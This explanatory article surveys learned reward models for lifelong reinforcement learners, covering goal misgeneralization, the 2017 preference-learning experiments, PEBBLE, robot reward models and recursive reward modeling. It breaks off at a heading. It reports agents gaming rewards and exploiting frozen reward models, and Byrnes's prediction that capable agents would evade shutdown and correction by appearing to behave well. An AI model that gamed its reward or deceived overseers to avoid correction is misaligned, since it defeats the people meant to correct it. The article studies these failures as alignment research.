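# Reward models trained on human preferences as the reward signal of a lifelong reinforcement learner

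## Reinforcement learning, learned rewards and the brain-like agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to increase a number it receives as it acts. This number is the reward, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. A reward function for chess is easy to write, with one point for a win and nothing for a loss, but nobody knows how to write one for most of what people want from a machine. Since 2017, engineers have been able to train a network to supply the reward instead. They show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, ask which clip in each pair is better, and train the network to predict the answers. The network, called a reward model, then produces a score that serves as the reward.

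If an agent kept learning for decades, as a person does, and all its reward came from a reward model trained on human preferences, what would the agent come to want? The question is interesting because animals also learn throughout their lives, and pain, hunger and their other innate drives play roughly the role that the reward model would play for the agent.

### Reward, value and plans

A household robot might work in one home for thirty years. Its *policy* maps the situation it is in to what it does next. Its *world model* is everything it has learned about how the home works, for example that plates break when they fall, that the dishwasher takes an hour and that the resident naps after lunch. The robot uses the world model to predict what an action would lead to, and *planning* means comparing such predictions before acting. The reward model is separate from the policy and the world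 model. It takes in a clip of what the robot has just done and returns a number.

Most steps in useful work earn nothing by themselves. Say the reward model gives 1 when clean plates go into the cupboard and 0 for everything before that. On immediate reward alone, the robot would have no reason to load the dishwasher. It needs an estimate of the reward still to come, and this estimate is the *value function*. The value of a situation *s* is

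V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at the next steps, E stands for the average over what might happen, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9 and three steps (load, wash, put away), washed plates have a value of 1, a loaded machine 0.9, and dirty plates in the sink 0.81. The reward for loading the machine is zero. The value of having loaded it is nearly as high as value gets in this example.

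The robot has to learn these figures. A standard method, temporal difference learning, nudges each estimate toward the reward just received plus the estimate for the situation that came next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next situation and α sets the size of the nudge. If every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.5, only "washed plates" changes on the first evening, from 0 to 0.5, because only that situation led directly to a reward. On the second evening "loaded machine" rises to 0.225, because it led to a situation that now has some value. The sink's estimate rises on the third, as value spreads backward from the reward to the situations that tend to precede it.

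Engineers supply the reward function, while the agent learns its value function from its own history and uses it to choose among plans. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, relies heavily on this point in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Such an agent generally evaluates an elaborate plan with its learned values, not the reward function. Suppose the robot's planner comes up with a new plan to throw the dirty plates away and order replacements. The world model predicts an empty sink and a full cupboard. In the robot's history, those results have always followed a proper wash, so the value function rates the plan highly and the robot carries it out. The reward model has a clip to score only after the robot has thrown away the resident's wedding china. If the score is low, the value estimate falls and the robot won't do it again.

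Unlike hunger, a reward model is a program that engineers could run on imagined footage while the robot is still planning. They would then depend on the world model to generate accurate footage. A clip is also too short to show the results of a plan that takes a year, so the value function would still have to estimate the reward that comes after the clip ends.

We can therefore say that an agent "wants" an outcome if its value function gives high ratings to plans that the agent expects to bring about that outcome. The reward function can reward something other than what the designers wanted, and the value function can give high ratings to plans that the reward function would not reward.

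### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

A gap between the designers' intention and the reward function leads to specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In a common example from the video game Coast Runners, the designers meant a boat to race round the course but used the game's score as the reward, and the boat ran up points by spinning in circles while on fire. The learning itself worked, since the boat became good at earning the reward. Similarly, a household robot might sweep crumbs behind the fridge because a clip of a bare counter scores as well as a clip of a clean kitchen.

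Goal misgeneralization arises further along, between the reward function and the agent's learned values. Even when the reward is correct, the agent can learn the wrong goal if two goals earned the same reward throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters then moved it to random places, the agent still jumped and dodged as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

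More varied experience helps. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it anywhere in the level. This remedy is easy to apply once someone knows to vary the coin's position, but in a home there is no obvious limit to the things that might need varying. If dirty plates have always been in the sink, the robot may have learned to value an empty sink, and nobody will find out until the resident leaves something else there, such as a wool sweater to soak.

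Byrnes calls the two failures outer and inner misalignment. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), the tenth post of an online series on brain-like AGI, he gives a reason to expect inner misalignment from capable agents in particular. Many value functions fit any given history of rewards but assign different values to situations that have not yet come up, and an agent that is good at having new ideas keeps producing such situations.

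### What "lifelong" adds

The CoinRun agent had stopped learning by the time the coin moved. Most machine learning systems are still trained first and then used without further learning. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that powerful agents should instead learn from one continuous stream of experience, retain what they learn for months and years, and pursue goals far in the future. The reward model of such a lifelong learner never stops scoring, and its scores keep changing what the agent values.

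Lifelong learning can also correct a misgeneralized goal. A lifelong CoinRun player that ran past the coin would get no reward for it, and its values would start to shift that same day. Byrnes concludes in *Foom & Doom 2* that goal misgeneralization matters much less for a continual learner than people who work on language models tend to assume, with two exceptions. The first is an irreversible act, where the correction comes too late. His examples include an agent that permanently edits its own reward function, and the wedding china is a household example. The second is deliberate avoidance, where an agent avoids an experience and so never gets the reward that would have changed its values. For example, a person may never try an addictive drug because they don't want to become someone who likes it.

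Continued learning does not, however, reduce specification gaming. It moves the agent's values toward the reward function, even if that function is wrong. A system that stops learning after a month can exploit only the loopholes it came across in that month, while the robot has thirty years to come across more and gets better at finding them as its world model grows.

Engineers now deal with loopholes by trial and error. They train the agent, watch it, switch it off when it misbehaves, change the reward and start again. For the boat, they might add waypoints along the course. *The technical alignment problem* accepts that this works well today but predicts that it will eventually fail. An agent that plans well enough would treat a possible shutdown or edit as an obstacle, and it could easily avoid both by appearing to behave well. That prediction requires an agent far more capable than the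 one steering the boat. A milder problem arises even with less capable agents, because nobody can restart a thirty-year run each time a fault appears years into it.

### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes starts from animals, the working examples of lifelong learners with rich world models. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) he divides the brain in two. The Learning Subsystem, more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. On his account, it produces useless output at first and learns everything it knows within the animal's lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired, and among other things it sends the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem. Innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry, are components of that reward. A goal such as getting out of debt develops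 from these drives together with a lifetime of learned content. It is not itself an innate drive, because the brainstem has no concept of debt.

*Brain-like AGI* is Byrnes's name for a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that invents things and carries out long projects using the same kind of algorithm as the brain. He classes it as a form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning that has not yet been invented. "Actor-critic" means that one part of the system proposes actions or thoughts and another part, the critic or value function, rates them. "Model-based" means that the system plans with a world model. The definition doesn't require a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain or human drives. The programmer has to supply a reward function. Byrnes points out that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games with a model it built itself, would make random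 moves forever if its reward were always zero.

The neuroscience is a disputed hypothesis. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents the two-part division favorably, but its author had been thinking along similar lines since 2016. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes counts many computational neuroscientists as likely allies and most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, as likely opponents, because the latter hold that evolution equipped the cortex with specialized modules. If the opponents are right, some human aims may owe more to inborn structure than to reward, and human decency is weaker evidence of what a reward signal can achieve by itself. The engineering question remains either way. Silver and Sutton arrive at a similar agent without relying on anatomy, and theirs also has a world model, a lifelong stream of experience and a network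 that supplies the reward.

### Why language models do not settle the question

Companies have trained language models on human preferences for years, and the results are mostly polite and helpful. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that this doesn't prove a learned reward would work for a lifelong reinforcement learner, because the reward does a different job in a language model. The model first learns to predict an enormous body of human text, and after that it already produces what a person might write. Preference training then favors some of those patterns over others.

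Byrnes illustrates the proportions with figures he admits are invented, for the chance that a model gives a correct proof of a hard theorem. Before any training the chance is 10⁻⁵⁰. Imitating text multiplies it by 10⁴⁷, to 0.1 percent. Preference training then raises it tenfold to 1 percent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30 percent. Byrnes allows that the balance could change if developers scale up this reinforcement learning, and says that worry about language models should then rise as well.

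A detail of the method makes the contrast sharper. Preference training usually maximizes something like

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the one has moved from the other. The factor β sets the price of moving. For a language model π₀ is a fluent imitator of people, so the penalty keeps the model close to something sensible. Without it, hard optimization finds text that the reward model scores highly by mistake, and the output may decay into one word repeated over and over. For an agent that learns from scratch, π₀ is the flailing of a newborn. A penalty strong enough to protect the reward model would hold the agent near the flailing, and a penalty weak enough to let it learn would protect very little.

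The record of language models is therefore poor evidence that a reward model could train a brain-like agent well. It is equally poor evidence that the result would be catastrophic, since a language model that keeps repeating one word does no harm, and the claim that a stronger learner would fail dangerously needs a separate argument. Byrnes's contrast is also clearest when the agent does no imitation learning, as he assumes of brain-like AGI. Silver and Sutton do not assume this. Their agents may use a language model to plan, and a household robot of that kind would get some of its habits from people and some from reward.

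Researchers disagree about what should supply the agent's reward. Silver and Sutton propose a network that combines signals from the world according to the user's goals, and they expect continuing feedback from users to correct its mistakes. Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that any reward that depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world, including one from a network trained on clips, will teach a capable agent to avoid getting caught. He proposes instead a short, readable program modeled on the innate drives behind human compassion and norm-following, which would respond to the agent's thoughts as well as its actions. DeepMind researchers have proposed MONA, a method that drops long-run reward and trains the agent on human approval of each step, so the person giving approval has to consider the long-term effects.

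## How agents learned Atari games and robot tasks from human comparisons

With a reward model, a person judges a small sample of an agent's behavior, and a neural network trained on those judgments scores the rest. Having a person watch the agent and reward it directly would be simplest, but an Atari agent may need thousands of hours of play, which is too much for a person to watch. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made learning from a reward model practical for large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People judged less than 1 percent of their agents' behavior.

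TAMER, an earlier system by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, also fitted a reward function to human feedback. A person watched the agent and rated its behavior, which was feasible because the agent could learn TAMER's tasks orders of magnitude faster than an Atari game. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) used comparisons of short clips instead of ratings, but they assumed that the reward measured closeness to some unknown target policy, and they never tested the method on real people. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) asked for comparisons of whole runs, but their tasks were small and the reward could depend only on hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human effort, because they used short clips, which take much less time to watch than whole runs.

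### Three processes running at once

Two networks learn side by side, a policy that plays and a reward model that scores the play. Three processes update them:

1. The agent plays, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the reward model's scores.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from that play and sends them to a person, who chooses the better clip of each pair.
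3. Another program fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps playing without waiting for an answer, and its reward function changes while it plays. The team therefore chose reinforcement learning algorithms that learn only from recent play and work fairly well when the reward changes.

The raters were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They got a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. They were told to pick the clip in which better things happen and to judge only what they could see in it. In Pong, for instance, knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle is good and letting it past your own is bad. Raters could also answer "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data. They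 took three to five seconds per answer on average.

The team also removed other clues to the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, since a network could learn to read it, and hid the signals that normally mark a lost life or the end of a game. In the robot tasks, episodes no longer ended when the robot fell. The agent could therefore learn about its goal only from the comparisons.

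### From a choice to a reward

The rater gives no numbers, yet the agent needs a number at every step. The link between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. Chess ratings rest on the same idea, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Here the "players" are clips. Let R(A) be the sum of the reward model's outputs over all the steps of clip A. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

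P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Suppose clip A has a summed reward of 3.0 and clip B has 2.0. Then exp(3.0) is about 20.1 and exp(2.0) about 7.4, so the predicted preference for A is 20.1/27.5, or 0.73. The prediction depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73. This is why the team rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before passing them to the agent.

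As the difference grows, the formula's prediction approaches certainty, but people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random. In the example, the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71.

Training adjusts the network to make the actual answers more probable. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons:

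loss = −[μ(A) · log P(A preferred) + μ(B) · log P(B preferred)]

where μ(A) is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and one half for a tie. If the person chooses A, as the network expected, the loss is −log 0.71, or about 0.35. If the person chooses B, it is −log 0.29, or about 1.23. The gradient, which tells the training program how far to move the network's weights, is also about 2.4 times as large after the unexpected answer. Say that one update after a choice of B moves the two sums from 3.0 and 2.0 to 2.8 and 2.2. The predicted preference for A then falls from 0.71 to 0.63.

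The 10 percent assumption also limits how much a mistaken answer changes the network. If the sums differ by 10 and the person picks the lower clip, the plain formula gives a loss of 10 and changes the network a lot. With the correction, the loss is 3 and the network barely changes. The drawback is that a correct answer would also do little to fix a reward model that is confidently wrong. The team also penalized large weights in the network, which discourages differences that large.

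The reward model can learn a reward for each step even though raters compare whole clips and don't mark which moments were good. In Pong, when a rater prefers a clip in which the agent scores, training raises the predicted reward for all 25 steps in that clip, including the uneventful ones. But uneventful steps appear about as often in rejected clips as in preferred ones, so over hundreds of comparisons the increases and decreases in their predicted reward roughly cancel. The predicted reward for frames where the ball gets past the opponent keeps rising.

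### Choosing what to ask

The system trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and used the average of their rescaled outputs as the reward. The models' predictions tend to differ more where there are few comparisons, so the spread is a rough guide to what the reward model has yet to learn. Before each batch of questions, the program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the predictions varied most. For example, if the three models put the chance that a person prefers clip A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the pair is worth asking about. The answer would probably be less informative if all three put it at 0.8.

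Christiano and colleagues chose which pairs to ask about by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed on them. When they chose pairs at random instead, the agent did better on some tasks. They call their selection rule a crude approximation to the value of an answer. They also trained with a single reward model. That run had no ensemble to measure disagreement, so it also had to use random pairs, and it should be compared with the random-pair run rather than with the full system.

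In another test, a program scored each clip with its true total reward, and the reward model learned to predict those scores instead of learning from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that their totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where the team had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. Because the scores were perfect, the test didn't examine the team's main reason for using comparisons, which was that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. Two other changes, discussed in later sections, mattered more. Using single frames instead of clips worked much worse on the robot tasks, and collecting all the labels before training began sometimes led to bizarre play.

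### What the 2017 agents learned

The first tasks were eight robot control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They ranged from balancing a pole to making a four-legged body called Ant run. Each task has a true reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, although their learning was less stable.

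The team also ran every task with synthetic labels, for which a program immediately picks the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as useful as synthetic ones and equally useful. On Ant, though, human labels worked better because the raters had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model had learned to reward the behavior that usually comes just before a success.

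Atari was harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each of the seven games. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the agents matched or came close to true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong. They got there more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved but never caught up. Human labels mostly did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic labels. The team suggests that the shortfall may have arisen because raters made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run differently, and labels arrived in bursts. With human labels the agent never beat the first level of Qbert, which raises the question of whether short clips show raters enough.

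On Enduro, a racing game, an agent trained on human comparisons did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own points. The game gives points for passing cars, and an agent that drives at random almost never passes one, so it has little to learn from. The raters preferred clips in which the car was at least catching up to others, which gave the agent a reward for progress.

The remaining experiments had no true reward to compare with. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, which normally runs on two legs, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. With about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior. The method is meant for tasks like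 the backflip, which had no obvious reward formula.

The results from human feedback are less certain than those from synthetic feedback. Each human-feedback curve shows a single run, while the other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. The researchers labeled two of the eight robot tasks themselves because time was short, and they gave all the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviors.

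### Demonstrations and the limits of human hints

Comparisons help only if some of the agent's clips are better than others. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must explore a maze of deadly rooms, an untrained agent's clips all look about equally bad. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* by giving the agent recordings of an expert player. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings and then improved through comparisons. In some runs, the program also created labels without human input by pairing the agent's early clips with the expert's and marking the expert's as better.

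The experiments covered nine games with up to 6,800 labels per run, most of them synthetic. Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons outperformed pure imitation in seven games and the human expert in two, Pong and Enduro. In the exploration games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

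Contractors labeled some of the runs. Human labels beat synthetic ones only in BeamRider, and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Raters tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This had helped in Enduro, but in these games it created what the team calls "reward pits", where the agent could collect reward by repeating a pointless movement. The raters had no way of knowing in which games their hints would help.

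Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. This never helped significantly, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agents did much worse. They learned behavior that raised the frozen model's predicted reward while the game score collapsed. When labeling continued alongside training, people or the labeling program could mark such behavior as bad once it became common, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation. This is probably the most important early result for a lifelong agent, because it makes continued labeling part of the method, though it is still unknown how long the labeling would have to go on.

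### Getting more from each answer

The 2017 agents learned from recent play and then discarded it, partly because its rewards would soon be out of date. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the old experience and corrected its rewards.

PEBBLE's agent stores each step and its reward in a memory called a replay buffer, and learns from random samples of it. Suppose the reward model scored a leg movement 0.2 last week but, after new comparisons, would now score it −0.1. If the stored reward stayed at 0.2, the agent would learn from an outdated score. PEBBLE therefore rescores the entire buffer each time the reward model changes. On a four-legged walking task, this relabeling alone greatly improved performance.

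PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before people make any comparisons. During this phase, the reward for reaching a situation is the logarithm of its distance from one of its nearest neighbors in memory, so the agent gets more reward for situations unlike those it has already seen. After 10,000 steps, it produces varied movements instead of random twitching, so the first comparisons are more informative.

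The main tests used a scripted teacher with access to the true reward. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched an agent trained directly on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method, even with 2,100 labels, did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched true-reward training on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button.

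The researchers then acted as the human teachers, watching one-second clips for at most an hour per task. They taught Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017, and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. The drop from 900 to 50 is impressive but has no exact measure, because both backflips were taught by researchers who knew the system and were shown on video rather than scored. Another test with human teachers dealt with specification gaming. Walker, a two-legged robot, earned the top score under the benchmark's hand-written reward by moving on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both legs.

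### Teachers who make mistakes

A scripted teacher that always picks the clip with the higher true reward is an unusually good teacher. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with worse ones. Their simulated teachers choose clip A with a probability proportional to

exp(β · Σ γ^(H−t) · r(t))

where r(t) is the true reward at step t of a clip of H steps. The number β sets how consistent the teacher is. At zero the answers are random, and as β grows the teacher approaches perfection. With γ below 1, the end of the clip counts for more than the beginning, as it might for a person with a short memory. Other teachers in the benchmark skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, call near-equal clips a tie, or give the wrong answer 10 percent of the time.

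The benchmark covers two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, all simulated, and no people took part. PEBBLE beat the updated 2017 method in most cases. Both methods learned fairly well when the teachers gave correct answers, including ties and skips. Both often did poorly with the inconsistent teacher and with the one that made mistakes 10 percent of the time. That error rate is not extreme. Christiano and colleagues allowed for raters answering at random 10 percent of the time, which would make 5 percent of all answers wrong, and the contractors' results on Atari suggest that real raters can be considerably less useful than a perfect program.

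B-Pref also compared ways of choosing questions and found that asking about uncertain pairs clearly beat asking at random on the four-legged robot. PEBBLE had found the same on that robot but no gain on simpler ones, and Ibarz and colleagues had dropped the technique on Atari because it slowed training without improving it. Choosing questions by uncertainty seems to help when the task is hard enough and the uncertainty estimate is good enough, but nobody has a rule for predicting when that will be the case.

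*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most research on human preferences in robotics uses synthetic labels from a known reward function, because collecting labels from people is expensive. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, simulates several users with different preferences on four MuJoCo robots and adds noise that changes 16 or 28 percent of their answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) included a test with crowd-sourced human labels, but for its data from real robots it used recorded success or failure as the preference instead of asking people to compare attempts.

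### People teaching real robots

On a real robot, each attempt takes time and a person usually has to put the objects back. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm four tasks: putting a cube in a chosen bowl, folding shorts, moving toast to a plate and setting a table. Human annotators compared pairs of complete attempts. The team found that the usual question of which attempt is better overall often had no clear answer. In one attempt the robot might pick up the toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast.

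Annotators named their own criteria, such as speed, hygiene or care, and chose a winner on each. For the toast task, they made 1,477 judgments on 295 pairs of attempts, using 41 labels. The reward model takes the video and the criterion's text as input, and training applies the same Bradley–Terry formula to each criterion separately. Across the four real tasks, the resulting policies beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials per method and task. In a simulated task of putting objects in containers, they succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for single comparisons, a difference within the margin of error.

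The Atari agents used reinforcement learning to maximize the reward model's scores directly, but this robot's policy learned to reproduce recorded attempts given their scores. The team then gave the policy high scores as input. A policy trained this way has less opportunity to find flaws in the reward model than one that maximizes the reward directly, so its success is weaker evidence of how the reward model would hold up under years of maximization.

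In *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026), a robot learned to peel real produce, then refined its peeling through training on human preferences. People scored each peel for thickness, length and continuity, which are easy to see but hard to express as a formula. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats human interventions as evidence of what the operator prefers. For example, an operator may take over because the arm is approaching a bell from a dangerous angle. The researchers tested this method on three tasks with a real arm.

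### One reward model for many tasks

The reward models described so far each learned one task from scratch. Researchers have also trained general reward models that judge from a video how well a robot carried out a written instruction. Recent ones start from vision-language models, which have already been trained on very large datasets of images and text. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 such models on a benchmark that people had checked, and found that more accurate reward models led to better reinforcement learning, in simulation and on real robots.

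In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without new human comparisons. They collected more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, and built the comparisons automatically. They ranked successful attempts above failed ones, videos that matched their instructions above videos of other tasks, and videos that ran forward above those in which part of the action played in reverse. The model also learned to estimate progress from successful recordings, on the assumption that a task is half done halfway through its video.

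They then used this model as the reward for a real robot arm that already had a general-purpose policy. The reward model scored progress and decided when the task was done, and a person only reset the scene. Within 45 minutes, success rose from 20 to 85 percent on a simple task and from 20 to 70 percent on a two-stage task. With RoboReward's model as the reward, the same setup reached 55 percent on the simple task and 20 percent on the two-stage task, because that model often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object. Human judgment still enters this method through the people who recorded the demonstrations and marked the failures.

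The rule that halfway through means half done holds for successful demonstrations but fails when a robot completes a step and then undoes it, for example by knocking over the cup it has just put down. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey by a different team, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators for this kind of error on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores were good enough to rank whole attempts, but scores during an attempt were less reliable. When elapsed time did not match the actual state of the task, most models' scores tracked elapsed time. None of the evaluators flagged cases where the camera could not see the part of the scene that decided the outcome.

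The survey argues that the accuracy a reward model needs depends on its use. To pick the best of ten recorded attempts, a model only has to rank them correctly. An agent that learns from the scores will also find the places where they are wrong. The survey cites an experiment in which training against a frozen reward model increased both task success and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object. In another experiment, on a real robot, reward models scored unsafe behavior too highly when human judges rejected it. A lifelong reward signal would be among the uses that need the most accuracy, since the agent would be optimizing against it for decades.

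All of these agents had bounded tasks chosen in advance. The Atari agents played for 50 million steps, or about 39 days of continuous play, in games whose rules never changed. Robometer's arm had a two-stage task, and RoboReward leaves longer multi-stage tasks to future work. None of the experiments followed a single agent through years of changing goals, which the household robot would face.

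## The case for steering a lifelong agent with a learned reward model

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes using the method from the 2017 Atari experiments for almost anything people might want an agent to do, and calls this approach reward modeling.

The team hoped to deal with every kind of specification gaming at once. Nobody can write a formula for "don't disable your off switch" or "don't break things on the way", but people recognize violations when they see them, so a reward model could in principle learn to give them low scores. The team presented this as a research direction with no guarantee of success, and set aside whose preferences an agent should follow.

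The proposal makes two assumptions. The first is that a network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want, and networks already learn concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. The second is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, a resident who can't cook can still tell the household robot that dinner was bad.

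If both assumptions hold, the user never has to explain which of forty steps ruined the sauce, because the learning algorithm works that out. The robot can also become better than its user. The Go program AlphaGo turned a game in its favor with move 37, which no human would have recommended. A judge who looks only at results can reward such a move without having thought of it. Leike and colleagues add that engineers could plug a more capable agent into the same setup as reinforcement learning improves. The Atari results suggest some caution here, since new agents exploited the frozen reward models that Ibarz's team gave them.

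### Why judging might be easier than doing

Leike and colleagues support their second assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Suppose you want a round trip through a network of towns that visits each town exactly once. With known algorithms, the time needed to find one can grow exponentially with the number of towns, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. In the analogy, the agent proposes the route and the user checks it.

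The team acknowledges that judging an answer is sometimes as hard as producing it. If a user asks a robot whether the boiler is safe and it answers only yes or no, the user can't judge the answer without already knowing it. The team suggests also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

The analogy also makes judging look easier than it often is, because a proposed route contains everything needed to check it. But a video of a clean kitchen doesn't show what is behind the fridge. Leike and colleagues list other results that an unaided person can't judge, such as machine code or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects come much later.

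"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling: a research direction" proposes *recursive reward modeling* for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Engineers first train an agent, A₁, on a task that people can judge on their own. A₁ then helps people judge a more capable agent, A₂, which helps them judge A₃. If A₂ writes a novel, its user would have to read the whole book to compare it with another. Assistant agents could summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is narrower than writing a novel, and the results are easier for people to judge.

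Ordinary reward modeling resembles asking "is there an x that passes the test?", or ∃x φ(x) in logical notation. One level of recursion allows questions such as "is there a plan x that survives every objection y?", or ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). One agent proposes the plan, another looks for objections, and the user judges the exchange. More levels allow more complicated questions.

An error by A₁ could make A₂ worse, and A₂ could pass on a larger error to A₃. Leike and colleagues leave open whether training can keep such errors small. They write that exploiting a reward model's mistakes, which they call reward gaming, is possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. Experiments on Atari games and simulated robots gave them some grounds for hope, but the recursive scheme was only a proposal.

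### Measured signals under a user's control

Silver and Sutton also want a learned reward, but they think human judgment is a poor main basis for it. An expert who rates a cake recipe before anyone has baked it is guessing at the result. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a better recipe if the expert doesn't recognize it as better. They would rather base the reward on the results of the agent's actions, including a person's report of how the cake tasted. This criticism only partly applies to comparisons of clips, because the judge sees what the agent did, but most clips end before the important consequences occur.

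Silver and Sutton's alternative starts with quantities that can already be measured in the world, such as heart rate, exam results, sales or energy use. None of these would be a good reward by itself for an agent meant to follow a user's wishes. They therefore propose a neural network that selects and combines the signals according to the user's goal. If the goal is to learn Spanish, the reward could be the user's exam results. If the goal is to get fitter, the reward could combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network is then adjusted according to the user's satisfaction.

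They call this a two-level optimization. At the lower level the agent maximizes the measured signals, and at the upper level the system changes how it combines those signals so that the user is happier with the result. Here is a toy version with invented numbers and only two signals:

reward = a × (thousands of steps) + b × (hours of sleep)

Suppose a and b both start at 1. A fitness assistant finds that when it suggests a walk at eleven at night, the user takes 3,000 more steps but sleeps an hour less. The reward changes by 3 − 1 = +2, so the assistant keeps suggesting the walk. After a week, the user complains of exhaustion, and the upper level raises b to 4. The same walk now changes the reward by 3 − 4 = −1, so the assistant learns to stop suggesting it.

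A single complaint from the user changes the weights, which affect every reward from then on, and the tracker supplies readings day and night without anyone having to judge them. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of autonomous learning in this way. This is a big attraction for a lifelong agent, since nobody can compare thirty years of clips.

The scheme also lets people correct mistakes during the agent's life. Silver and Sutton consider the thought experiment of an agent that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because its reward counts paperclips. In their version, people would show concern long before that point, and the reward function would change in response. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits a loophole. They admit that the scheme doesn't guarantee perfect alignment and that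 agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

Their proposal is about agents that learn mainly from experience, but they sketch the two-level reward without testing it. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about a hundred thousand human-written proofs and generated a hundred million more. AlphaProof worked with a formal proof system, which can check a proof exactly, whereas it is much harder for a network to infer what a user means by "fitter".

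### Byrnes's reply about bad options

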